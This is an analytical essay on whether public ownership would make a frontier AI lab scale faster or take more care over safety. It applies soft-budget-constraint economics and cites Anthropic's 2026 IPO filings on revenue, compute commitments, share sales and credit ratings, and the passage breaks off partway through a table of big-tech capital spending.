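# Would a State AI Lab Scale Faster Without Capital Markets to Restrain It?

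## The two opposing claims about public money and AI safety

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both are companies funded by customers, investors and lenders. A state lab would do the same work, but a government would own it and pay for it mainly from public funds.

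During 2026, American politicians, columnists and think tanks argued over whether the government should take some or all of the AI industry into public ownership. Both sides make claims about safety that depend on how a lab is funded. Some people expect a publicly funded lab to take more care, because it would not have to rush products to market. Others expect it to be more dangerous, because no investor could refuse it money.

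### What a lab spends, and where the money comes from

Scaling means increasing the computing power a lab uses to build and run its models, which also takes more money, chips and electricity. Labs scale because models built with more computing power have generally been more capable. Computing power is the largest item in their budgets.

The clearest figures come from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculated in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that less than a third of this went on serving paying customers. At least $5.9 billion went on training new models, research and the company's own use of Claude. So somebody has to fund most of this computing before it brings in revenue, if it ever does.

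Customers provide a good part of the money. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in those six months and still made an operating loss of $693 million, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Investors supply more, including about $18 billion so far from Amazon and about $23 billion from Google, which both also rent computing power to Anthropic and sell models that compete with Claude. Lenders contribute indirectly. A company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips with it and rents them to Anthropic, and the first deal of this kind raised $35 billion. In November 2026 Anthropic listed on the stock market and raised $81.3 billion, with another $26 billion from a private sale of shares, according to *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

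By comparison, commitments for future computing total nearly $900 billion. Many are take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer must pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion on such terms by 2033, and Amazon $110 billion by 2036. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a lab would "go bankrupt" if it ordered computing years ahead expecting its revenue to grow ten-fold a year and it grew only five-fold.

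A state lab would depend on appropriations, which are a legislature's permission to spend a stated sum on a stated purpose, often for one year. The lab would not have to sell anything to get the next appropriation, but it would have to keep the support of legislators and officials. If it spent its first funding without a result, the government could refinance it by giving the same project new money. Governments often do this because, once the first money is spent, finishing tends to look cheaper than stopping.

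### Hard and soft budgets

Economists say an organisation has a hard budget constraint if it must shrink or close when its income and any funding it can raise do not cover its costs. It has a soft budget constraint if it expects a funder to cover its losses and plans accordingly.

One café owner pays her rent from the café's takings and will lose the lease after a few bad months. Another owner on the same street has a rich father who has always made up the shortfall. In a slow week, the first owner may be tempted to sell yesterday's cream cakes, which the second has no reason to do. But the second has already ordered another oven and leased the shop next door, because her father will pay if the customers never come. Her budget is soft because she expects his money, even though he may pay nothing in a good year.

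The cream cakes and the second oven are, more or less, the two claims about a state AI lab.

### The claims, step by step

Claim A is the hopeful one.

1. Revenue pressure is the need to sell products soon enough to pay costs and debts and to keep investors' support. It causes safety shortcuts: testing, security or oversight work that a lab skips, shortens or overrules to save time or money.
2. Public funding removes revenue pressure.
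3. So a state lab would take fewer safety shortcuts.

Claim B starts from the same change and ends somewhere else.

1. Two things limit how fast a private lab scales. One is capital-market discipline, the influence that investors and lenders have when they set the price of money, attach conditions to it or refuse it. The other is the risk that the firm fails.
2. Public funding removes both.
3. So a state lab would scale faster.

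Claim B bears on safety only if faster scaling leaves less time to understand each generation of models before the next one arrives. Its supporters usually take this for granted.

The two arguments are compatible because Claim A is about how much care a lab takes over a given model, while Claim B is about how quickly the models grow. Suppose a private lab plans four months of safety testing before a release and cuts it to three because sales are slipping. A state lab might use all four months but increase its computing power so fast that its testers keep finding abilities nobody has designed a test for. Both claims would then be true, and whether the public was any safer would depend on which effect was larger. The two effects are also hard to separate, since the same investor who wants a return by next year may also refuse to provide more money.

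### Who has argued for Claim A

The fullest recent statement comes from the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They point out that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared what Google and Meta would do with AI, and argue that the same market incentives then "co-opted" them. They propose that if investors decide the two labs will never make an adequate profit, the government should nationalize both and split each in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress. The side that runs models for users would become a utility, like a water company, with local or regional owners and regulated fees. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and salaries would fall to civil-service levels.

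Schneier and Sanders also answer Claim B. They think rival labs repeat each other's training runs at ever larger scale partly to feed "investor hype", and that a public owner could instead limit training resources according to cost and benefit to the public. On their view, private finance drives scaling, so removing it would slow scaling down. Their case depends heavily on Congress keeping to such a limit, but they do not explain what would make it do so.

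Others have argued for the first premise of Claim A without the rest. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article at Common Dreams, argues that fixed computing commitments and quarterly guidance to shareholders together create "a powerful incentive against any pause", even one the company's own safety researchers wanted. It proposes licensing and liability law but would leave the labs in private hands. In the chapter *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former AI-lab employee, describes the labs as startups "with all the usual commercial incentives" and warns that competition could push all of them to race through the most dangerous stage of development.

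### Who has argued for Claim B

In that same chapter, Aschenbrenner predicts that Congress "will appropriate trillions for chips and power". He offers this as a reason to expect that a government project would win, so his text contains premises of both claims, and he doesn't present them as being in tension. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also hoped for speed when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what people can do. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that such a project could bring scaling forward by about two years, assuming ample money and political support. That assumption is Claim B's second premise, so their estimate is not evidence for that premise.

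Before the present boom in AI finance, critics of nationalisation were already warning that a state lab could scale faster than a private one. They compared the American government's spending of about $6 trillion a year with the roughly $0.2 trillion spent by Alphabet, Google's parent company. They added that a race between nations could turn more hostile than a race between companies. Their comparison shows what a government could spend if it chose to, but governments spend far less than that on research. Congress manages a research budget of about $200 billion for all purposes, according to Schneier and Sanders, and Anthropic raised more than half that amount from investors in its November share sales.

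Others dislike public ownership because they expect it to slow AI down. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer argues that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserved support, and that competition and innovation would stagnate. If he is right, Claim B's conclusion is false regardless of the budget.

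### What each claim depends on

Claim A's first premise is that labs take shortcuts because they need revenue. A lab may also hurry because it fears that a less careful rival will get there first, and public money does not remove that fear while the rivals remain. The two motives are hard to separate in Anthropic's prospectus. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as a promise to slow development only if the whole industry does, and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals unless its models learn to improve themselves. Anthropic also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while demand for Claude was still growing, according to another passage of the prospectus that the Indian Express reported in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). This counts against the premise, but it was one delay by a company with plenty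 of cash, and a lab close to default might have behaved differently.

Claim A also holds only if the public funder adds no pressure of its own. President Trump has rejected calls for a slower pace and pointed to China, saying "Whoever wins AI wins", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A lab that answered to him would have no quarterly guidance to meet, but it might well have a deadline. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* says that a single project would end racing between Western labs, but that the United States might then either speed up or slow down in its competition with China.

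Claim B depends mainly on whether money now limits scaling. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its current trend, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips and energy. Anthropic's accounts suggest that cash was not the problem in mid-2026. The company had raised $141.1 billion in its lifetime and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It told investors that demand for Claude exceeded the computing power available to serve it, and a government with trillions to spend would also have had to wait for chips.

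Still, financial constraints may have contributed to the shortage. Labs order capacity a year or more before they use it, so a shortage today probably reflects, in part, how much they dared to order earlier. Amodei described that caution in his remark about bankruptcy. Suppliers also rely on lenders, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its contracted capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if outside financing becomes unavailable or more expensive.

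Claim B also depends on the legislature being willing to keep paying when results disappoint, and on the government wanting more scale. The second condition holds for the government Aschenbrenner describes but not for the one Schneier and Sanders have in mind.

### Which proposals would replace private finance

The second premise of both claims is that public funding removes something, but several of the plans called nationalisation would remove very little.

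A crash programme on the Manhattan Project model would replace private finance for scaling, but it would not have to abolish the companies. *Situational Awareness* predicts something like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, the labs and the cloud companies. Shareholders would still own the companies, while Congress would fund the chips.

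National laboratories would replace private finance most completely, at least for research. The utilities in Schneier and Sanders's plan would still charge fees and raise capital for new data centres, so they would remain under some revenue pressure. Their plan also depends on the markets first rejecting the labs, but in November 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, sets no such condition. He argues that a few oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction, a concern about power more than about shortcuts.

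In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim takes as his model the Tennessee Valley Authority, through which the United States extended public control over hydroelectric power. He reports calls for a larger government role in computing, electricity and data. A public authority that owned data centres would take over the most expensive part of scaling, and the labs could stay private and sell products. Kim also mentions golden shares, which would give a government a veto when public safety is at stake but would bring the lab no money.

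Government shareholdings, from a small stake up to the half that Senator Bernie Sanders wants, would add an investor to a lab's existing ones. The lab would still sell products, borrow and answer to markets, although its lenders might start to assume that the government would never let it fail.

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (Cairo Review, 2026) considers outright takeover the least likely course in the United States, barring a crisis. It expects the labs to become like defence contractors, with private owners, security clearances, compulsory reporting and government priority in an emergency. Officials would then have a say in which models a lab may release, and the lab would still owe Google and Amazon their minimum payments.

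## How a budget constraint becomes soft

The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that state-owned firms in socialist countries could lose money year after year and stay open. The authorities would provide a subsidy, a tax exemption or a loan on easy terms, and managers came to expect it. In *The soft budget constraint*, Kornai (2014) dated his first statement of the idea to 1976 and objected to economists who use it only for rescues of loss-making socialist firms, since the same pattern occurs in many other kinds of organisation. It is therefore reasonable to apply the idea to an AI lab.

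Kornai (1986) argues in *The Soft Budget Constraint* that a budget is softer the more probable it seems that someone else will cover any overspending. So a lab that Congress bailed out once, angrily, might still have a fairly hard budget.

### Investment hunger

Kornai argued that managers nearly everywhere want to expand, because a bigger firm brings them more standing and newer equipment. In a private firm, the owner also worries that the new factory won't pay, and the worry grows with the size of the investment. Managers in socialist firms had little reason to worry, because the state would absorb the loss. They asked for new plant in good years and bad, which Kornai called "investment hunger". The planners' allocation or a lack of steel and builders stopped them, but doubt about the return hardly ever did.

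With chips and electricity in place of steel, this is very nearly Claim B. But a soft budget doesn't automatically make a firm buy more. *The Kornai effect and soft budget constraints* (1995) worked out the conditions under which it does, for subsidy rates that are fixed, random or partly influenced by the firm. A lump sum that comes whatever the firm does gives it no reason to order another machine, whereas a ministry that pays part of every bill makes each machine cheaper for the firm. An annual appropriation looks more like the lump sum, as long as the lab doesn't expect Congress to top it up during the year.

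### Who does the rescuing, and why

Kornai later wrote *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (2003) with Eric Maskin and Gérard Roland, and it gives the definition most economists now use. The rich father in the café example corresponds to what they call the supporting organisation, which is willing to cover all or part of another organisation's deficit.

The help can be cash, tax relief, cheap credit or something less direct, such as protection from imports. A funder may offer it in the hope of recovering part of what it has already put in. Politicians may want to avoid layoffs, or to avoid admitting that they backed a failure. Officials may fear that one collapse will bring down other firms, or they may be corrupt. Several of these motives could easily apply to a state AI lab at once. For example, the legislators who voted for a data centre and the town that supplied its workers would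 not want it to stand empty.

Kornai put most weight on paternalism, meaning that officials feel solidarity with the firms they oversee and won't let them fail. *The Soft Budget Constraint at 40* disputes this and argues that other causes are stronger. The cause matters for a state lab. If it is paternalism, a government could perhaps reduce the problem by appointing less indulgent officials, but that would help much less if even tough-minded officials had good financial reasons to keep paying.

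### Why a single rich funder keeps paying

In *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) used a model to show that a funder concerned only with profit might still rescue bad projects.

Suppose a good project costs $100 million and returns $130 million after a year. A poor project also costs $100 million but returns nothing after a year. If the funder then spends another $100 million, the poor project returns $120 million at the end of the second year.

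| | Good project | Poor project, stopped | Poor project, finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spent | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total returned | 130 | 0 | 120 |
| Funder's result | +30 | −100 | −80 |

The manager knows from the start whether her project is a poor one, but the funder can't tell until it has paid the first 100. No funder would knowingly begin a poor project, since it loses at least 80. But a year later, the first 100 is gone whatever the funder does, and another 100 will bring in 120. The funder finishes the project because doing so cuts its total loss from 100 to 80.

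The funder would like to announce in advance that it never funds a project twice. Nobody would believe it, because once a project needs more money, both the funder and the manager will prefer to continue. Economists call this a commitment problem.

Completing a project helps the manager's reputation and skills, and perhaps her comforts. A cancelled project leaves her worse off than if she had never started, because she has worked for no benefit. So a manager with a poor project applies for money only if she expects the funder to keep financing it until it is finished. With one rich funder she does expect that, so she applies. The funder may well go on lending anyway, because it breaks even as long as at least eight projects in every eleven are good. Eight gains of 30 cover three losses of 80.

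Dewatripont and Maskin conclude that softness is the "normal" state of affairs, and that what needs explaining is how a budget ever becomes hard.

### What changes when the project needs a new lender

Their explanation is that the money for the second year may come from a different lender. Suppose the original lender had only 100, so the manager of the poor project has to find a new one. The new lender could also pay 100 and receive 120, but the change of lender matters because of how the project came to be worth 120.

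The project's value depends on how closely the original lender supervised it during the first year. Suppose the finished project will sell for 150 if it works and for nothing if it doesn't. Close supervision gives it a 90% chance of working and costs the lender 15 in time and effort, so the project is worth 135 minus 15, or 120. With careless supervision, the chance falls to 60% and the project is worth 90.

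A single funder supervises closely. It pays 15 and raises the expected sale price by 45, all of which it keeps.

With two lenders, the new one can't see how well the original lender supervised the project, so it can only ask for a fixed payment, due only if the project sells. If it assumed close supervision, it would ask for about 111, because a 90% chance of 111 is worth 100. That would leave the original lender with only 39 from a successful sale. Close supervision would then raise the original lender's expected income by about 12 but cost 15, so it wouldn't supervise closely. The new lender can foresee this, so it values the project at 90 and doesn't lend. Asking for a higher payment wouldn't help, because at a 60% chance of a sale it would need 167, and the project sells for at most 150.

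The manager also expects this, so she doesn't propose the poor project. The lenders therefore finance only good projects, because each has less money than the single rich funder and knows less about what the other has done, not because either is stricter.

The result holds only for projects of middling quality, so the model doesn't predict that a rich funder will pay for every project. Continuing has to be worth more than its cost under one funder and less than its cost under two. Here the cost is 100, and continuing is worth 120 with one funder and 90 with two. If the unfinished project were worth only 95 to a single funder, that funder would stop too, and if it were worth 110 even to a pair of lenders, they would finish it.

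Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, describe a model by Huang and Xu that reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. Two investors each have private information about how best to continue a project. Each has an incentive to distort what they know, so they can't agree on a plan, and closing the project may be better than choosing a plan at random. Venture capitalists often invest together in risky young companies, and on this account doing so makes it easier to give up on them.

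How soft a budget constraint becomes depends on how much uncommitted money one funder holds, whether that funder is public or private. Dewatripont and Maskin describe the central authority in a planned economy as "too liquid", since it can print money to refinance projects. In their terms, a large bank that has already lent everything behaves much like a small one. A ministry with a fixed sum and no hope of more would also resemble a small bank, and some legislatures have stopped expensive projects. A private lab with a lot of cash would resemble a rich funder when it funds its own research teams. Anthropic, for example, could use its cash reserves to pay for the second year of a disappointing project without asking anyone outside the company.

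### What strict lenders give up

Dewatripont and Maskin also found a cost to divided lending, and it resembles Claim A.

They add a project that is slow but very good. Suppose it costs 100 in each of two years and then returns 260, for a profit of 60. At the end of the first year, lenders can't distinguish it from the poor project, because neither has returned anything. If lenders assume that any unfinished project is a poor one, they refuse to fund the second year. Capable managers expect this and choose the quick project that earns 30. Lenders then never see a good slow project, so nothing contradicts their assumption.

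A market of large, patient funders can also sustain itself. If nine of ten managers are capable and all nine choose the slow project, the funders earn 540 on them. Even with careless supervision, they lose only 110 on the tenth, which leaves 430. Strict lenders avoid the poor project and earn 270 on nine quick ones. The patient funders earn more in this example, but the ranking would change if there were many more poor managers.

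Dewatripont and Maskin had in mind the difference between British and American firms, which were under more pressure for early results, and German and Japanese ones. An AI lab that wanted an extra year to test a model would face a similar problem, because an outside lender could have trouble telling it from a lab whose model doesn't work. A state funder that could afford to wait might give both labs the year. Its ability to wait removes the pressure for quick results but also makes it difficult to stop a failing project, so Dewatripont and Maskin's model gives some support to both claims about public money.

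The model is less informative about how fast a lab would grow, because every project in it costs 100 a year and nobody can ask for 500. A rich funder finances more bad projects and finishes them, which raises total spending, but the desire for ever larger projects comes from what Kornai calls investment hunger. A defense of Claim B needs both the model and investment hunger.

### Screening research at the start because stopping is hard

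A funder that knows it will struggle to stop projects can try to choose them better. Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, applied this reasoning to research, where even the inventor doesn't know at first whether an idea will work.

Maskin and Xu set out the stages of the model. Suppose an idea costs 20 to research and then 80 to develop. A cheap idea then earns 130 on average, for a profit of 30. An expensive one costs another 100 before it can earn the same 130, for a loss of 70. The researchers learn which kind they have after spending the first 20, but the funder learns only after paying for development as well.

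With a hard budget, researchers who discover that their idea is expensive know that nobody will pay the last 100 it needs, so they give up at once and the funder loses 20. With a soft budget, they say nothing and go on to development. By the time the funder learns that the idea is expensive, it has already spent 100. Spending another 100 will earn 130, so it pays, and it loses 70 overall instead of 20.

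This changes which ideas are worth trying. The funder that can stop early makes money on average if an idea has more than a 40% chance of being the cheap kind, while the funder that can't stop needs more than 70%. The second funder would have to turn down an idea with a 50% chance, unless a committee of experts could pick out the better ideas beforehand.

So the soft funder sets up committees to screen ideas in advance. According to Maskin and Xu, the Soviet Union used this kind of screening intensively. The committees take time, and they reject some promising ideas because they judge them before anyone has tried them. Qian and Xu find that the damage is greatest where people know little in advance and where the research stage is cheap. In the example, if research cost only 5 and development 95, a funder that can stop early would try any project with better than a one-in-seven chance of success.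 The soft funder would still need a 70% chance, because it will pay for development whatever the research shows.

Qian and Xu think this explains why planned economies did so badly at computers and much better at nuclear power and aerospace. A committee could judge an aircraft design on paper because the physics of flight was well understood from the outset, but computer science was still new. In an earlier version of the work, *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies* (1992), Qian and Xu also argued that a central funder would run fewer research projects in parallel, which lowers the chance that any of them succeeds. Schneier and Sanders complain that AI labs repeat one another's work. Some of that repetition is surely waste, but several attempts at the same problem can be worth paying for when nobody knows which approach will work.

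Drug research provides a partial test. In *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures*, Guo, Huang and colleagues studied drugs with new active molecules that the American regulator approved between 1998 and 2018. Firms in capitalist economies discovered all of them, and American firms introduced 56%. Large drug companies that formed more research alliances with other firms discovered more of these drugs. The researchers' explanation is that even a big private company finds it hard to stop a project it owns outright, and that sharing ownership with outsiders makes its threat to stop the project credible.

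The comparison between countries is weak evidence for this. The Soviet Union no longer existed in 1998, and its successor states differed from the United States in wealth and many other ways, not only in having soft budgets. The link with alliances is more relevant because it comes from comparing private companies, but a company with better scientists might both attract more partners and find more drugs. Guo and colleagues also cite Kornai's count of 87 breakthrough innovations, all from capitalist economies. That list must omit the first satellite, which was Soviet. The omission matters on Qian and Xu's account, because space was one of the fields where central funding should have done well.

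### What this predicts for a state AI lab

The theory predicts that a state lab would be slow to approve new work and would find it hard to stop work it had begun.

Slow approval might delay nearly everything a state lab does except scaling, so it counts against Claim B less than it first appears to. A lab that needs a committee's consent for each new direction should move more slowly than one that can try an idea and drop it, but Qian and Xu's distinction between familiar and unfamiliar technology suggests that the delay would be uneven. Training a larger version of an existing model is closer to aerospace than to early computing in this respect, since earlier models give a fair idea of what more computing power will achieve. A committee could judge that proposal without much difficulty. It would have much more trouble assessing a new kind of model, or a new way of testing or controlling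 one. Those projects are also cheap to try on a small scale, and screening does the most harm to projects of that kind.

The difficulty in stopping fits Claim B better. Suppose a state lab has half-built a data centre for a model, and early results are poor. The money already spent no longer matters to the decision. If the finished centre would be worth more than the cost of finishing it, officials have a sound financial reason to continue, and they would have the same reason halfway through the next one. This is a problem for safety because some dangers become visible only during training. No committee could have screened for them at the start, so the lab would need to be good at stopping partway through, which is where it would be weakest according to this theory.

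### Conditions that would change the prediction

The single funder in the model keeps funding the project because it supervises well. Dewatripont and Maskin assume that information passes more easily inside one hierarchy than between rival banks, and they acknowledge that this is an idealisation. If a government department supervised its lab as carelessly as the two lenders in the example, the unfinished project would be worth 90, and a department that cared only about money would stop funding it. Bad supervision therefore makes the budget constraint harder in this model. Governments that keep paying for badly run projects must have some other motive, probably one of the political ones.

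Hard budgets also deter poor projects only if cancellation hurts the people who propose them. Managers who gain from a project even when the funder stops it will propose poor ones under any system of finance. An AI researcher who has spent a year with the world's largest computers may leave a cancelled project with valuable skills and several job offers. The threat of cancellation would not deter her much, whether she worked for the state or for a private lab.

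Public ownership can make a project harder to stop, regardless of how much money the state has to spare. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Li in which the manager of a state firm shares in the decision to continue, while a private bank decides alone. Suppose that finishing a project would lose the funder 10 but is worth 30 to the manager. A private bank would stop it. The state would have to pay the manager 30 to agree to stop, which is more than the 10 it would save, so the project continues. The director of a national laboratory has no formal vote in Congress, but a director with friends on the relevant committee may have nearly as much influence over the decision.

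Maskin and Xu report, however, that the prospect of better projects can harden a budget. Finishing the poor project gains 20 on a further 100, while a new good project gains 30, so a funder that can afford only one will choose the new project. A legislature faces the same kind of choice between a data centre and hospitals unless it can borrow enough for both.

Shortages can also impose some of the discipline of a hard budget. Maskin and Xu summarise Qian's argument that refinancing doesn't help a manager who can't buy the materials she needs, so scarcity discourages poor projects that money would have kept going. Frontier labs already wait for chips. As long as they do, a state lab with a soft budget could order more chips than it could get, unless the government used its powers to move the lab to the front of the queue.

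The funder's goal is the condition that matters most for safety. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the funder wants profit. They note that a funder that cared about the welfare of everyone involved would refinance even more readily, because it would add the manager's benefit to the return. Maskin and Xu make the same point about a government that values jobs. If an unfinished project is worth 90 in money and the government values the jobs it supports at 25, the total is 115, so the government pays the next 100. Valuing prestige or military advantage would have the same effect.

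But welfare also includes harm to the public, which neither paper counts. Suppose that finishing a model would cost 100, return 120 and expose the public to risks worth 30. A private funder that bears none of the harm would gain 20, so it continues. A government that counts the harm would expect a net loss of 10, so it stops. Here the state is the stricter funder, however much money it has. Developers who expected this might not propose such a model, just as the manager facing two lenders doesn't propose a poor project.

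In this example, the government stops only if the harm exceeds 20 plus whatever value it places on jobs, prestige and staying ahead of rivals. If it values staying ahead of China at 50, the harm has to exceed 70. A private funder may also bear some of the harm through lawsuits or lost customers, which narrows the difference between it and the government.

The government would also have to learn about the harm in time. In the economic model, the funder always learns that a project is poor because it has produced no return by the end of the year. A dangerous ability in a half-trained AI system may give no such sign, and the people most likely to notice it are the managers who would lose out if the project were cancelled. One remedy is to pay in stages and have outside testers report before each payment. Without a check like this, a government that meant to count public harm could still pay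 the second 100 because nobody had told it of any.

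## How capital markets limit what private labs can spend

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a project stops when its manager needs money from a new funder and that funder refuses. A private AI lab depends on money from several groups that could likewise withhold it. Customers can leave, investors can decline to buy its shares, and lenders can refuse a loan or charge more for it. Lenders can also refuse the companies that build its data centres. A lab inside a large technology company has to persuade its parent instead. Claim B assumes that these groups hold scaling back, and the events of 2026 allow a fair test of that assumption.

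Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Anthropic's come mostly from the prospectus it filed in October 2026 and amended a week later. The annual accounts in an American prospectus are audited, but quarterly and half-year figures normally aren't. The regulator vouches for neither, according to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), although investors can sue over false statements. OpenAI is still private, so most of what outsiders know about its cash comes from a leaked presentation and from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

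### Customers

Customers can withhold money from a lab faster than anyone else. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of their contracts let them cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and they can decide based only on this month's models and prices. Zvi thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI during the summer because people disliked several of its models. Even so, Anthropic's revenue grew 47%, from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third.

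If customers left, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers for most of the computing power it had reserved. It could cut only the spending it hadn't yet committed to, such as new hires, next year's orders and short-term capacity rentals.

In the third quarter Anthropic had the opposite problem, because customers wanted more computing than it had booked. It usually books 12 to 18 months ahead, but it bought another $5 billion of capacity on short contracts at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The company named this as a main cause of its $567 million operating loss, which followed a $974 million operating profit the quarter before. The loss also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without that charge, the quarter would have shown a profit.

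The headlines also reported a much larger net loss of $23.29 billion for the quarter. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) attributes most of the net loss for the year so far to changes in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. When Anthropic becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and accountants record the increase as a loss. That loss has almost no bearing on whether the company can pay its bills.

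Anthropic has tried to make it harder for customers to leave by offering lower rates to businesses that commit to a minimum payment for several years. By June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which would have covered roughly one more quarter of computing at the third quarter's rate.

### Buyers of shares

Investors can refuse to fund a lab when it sells new shares, but once they have paid, they have little influence until it wants to sell more. They can sell their shares to somebody else, which lowers the share price but takes no cash away from the lab. At Anthropic, they also can't outvote the managers, because the seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters and a separate trust chooses most of the board.

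So far Anthropic has found investors easily. In September 2025 it planned to raise $5 billion, drew up to $25 billion of investor interest and raised $13 billion, according to unnamed people cited by 王 in *Anthropic完成130億美元融資 估值近三倍跳至1830億美元*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that investors put in more than $90 billion during the first five months of 2026.

The stock-market listing in November was a harder test, because buyers had just seen the accounts and technology shares were falling. In early October prospective investors thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered that to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion after a company briefing, and some talked of $1.1 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Two weeks later Anthropic sold about 19% more shares than planned, at $83 each, above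 the $70 to $78 range it first proposed, as Khaleej Times reported.

The founders sold some of their own shares in the listing, so roughly $79 billion of the $81.3 billion went to Anthropic. The private sale brought in the other $26 billion. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). By the following Tuesday they had fallen to $81.90, slightly below the sale price, but the drop didn't reduce the amount Anthropic had raised.

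Investors' doubts left Anthropic's existing owners with a smaller share of the company. Anthropic sold about 7% of itself at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, rather than the roughly 5% it would have sold for the same cash at $2 trillion. It still raised more than it had set out to raise.

### Lenders

A lender gets back at most the loan plus interest, however well the lab does. So lenders care less about how large Anthropic might become than about whether it might fail. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* argues that a high share price reassures lenders, but that debts must be repaid in cash.

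Credit-rating agencies grade borrowers on this risk. Investors call anything rated below BBB− "junk", and many pension funds and insurers are not allowed to buy it. The American market for better-rated company bonds is worth about $8.6 trillion and the junk market about $1.7 trillion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*. A rating therefore affects how many investors can lend and what they charge.

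In June 2026 the rating agency Kroll rated Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade. Its analysts had too little information to build a full financial model, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating*. The rating covered $4.4 billion of the debt in the first $35 billion chip-rental deal. Broadcom, which makes the chips, guaranteed the rest. Lenders charged 5.75% on the part Broadcom guaranteed and 8.5% on the part that relied on Anthropic, a difference of 2.75 percentage points for taking Anthropic's risk.

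Some forecasters had expected Anthropic to reach investment grade by the end of 2026. After the amended prospectus revealed the full size of its commitments, bond-fund managers told the Wall Street Journal that they expected the three large agencies to rate its debt as junk, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). The riskier debt from its chip deals has traded at yields above 10%. Lenders became more doubtful within weeks of seeing the new evidence, much as textbooks describe capital-market discipline.

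But Anthropic has hardly borrowed from these people directly. Its debt at the end of June was $6.2 billion of convertible notes held by Amazon, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). Banks have also given it a $15 billion credit line, with an interest rate that depends on its credit rating. It can borrow up to $77 billion more from Amazon, Google and Broadcom.

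Those three companies sell Anthropic computing power or chips, so much of what they lend is likely to come back to them as orders. A supplier that turns Anthropic down may lose one of its largest customers, while a pension fund would lose only some interest, so the supplier has a reason to lend whether or not the loan is a good one. In October Broadcom backed a second chip deal, worth $63 billion, by promising to cover the senior lenders if the chips lose value.

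The risk remains, and investors have started to charge Broadcom for it. The cost of insuring its debt rose sharply in the autumn, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*. If that cost kept rising, Broadcom might offer fewer guarantees, and Anthropic would have to pay for chips from its own cash, sell more shares or order fewer chips. If it ordered fewer, the shortage would come about a year later, when the missing chips would have arrived.

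### A rich parent

Alphabet and Meta develop frontier models and already earn large profits from advertising. Amazon and Microsoft build data centres for their own models and for other labs. All four companies' chief executives and boards decide how much to spend on AI, and they can go on spending for years after outside investors have lost patience. Mark Zuckerberg personally controls Meta, which makes him the nearest private equivalent to the single rich funder described in the previous section.

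It has also become less rich. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. The quarterly figures below come mainly from a Financial Times count reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The plans for Amazon and Microsoft come from LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), and those for Alphabet and Meta are the companies' own forecasts.

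| $ billion | Capital spending, July–September 2026 | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 | Capital spending planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.8 | −33.5 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +18.6 | about 175 |
| Meta | 35 | −2.1 | 135–145 |

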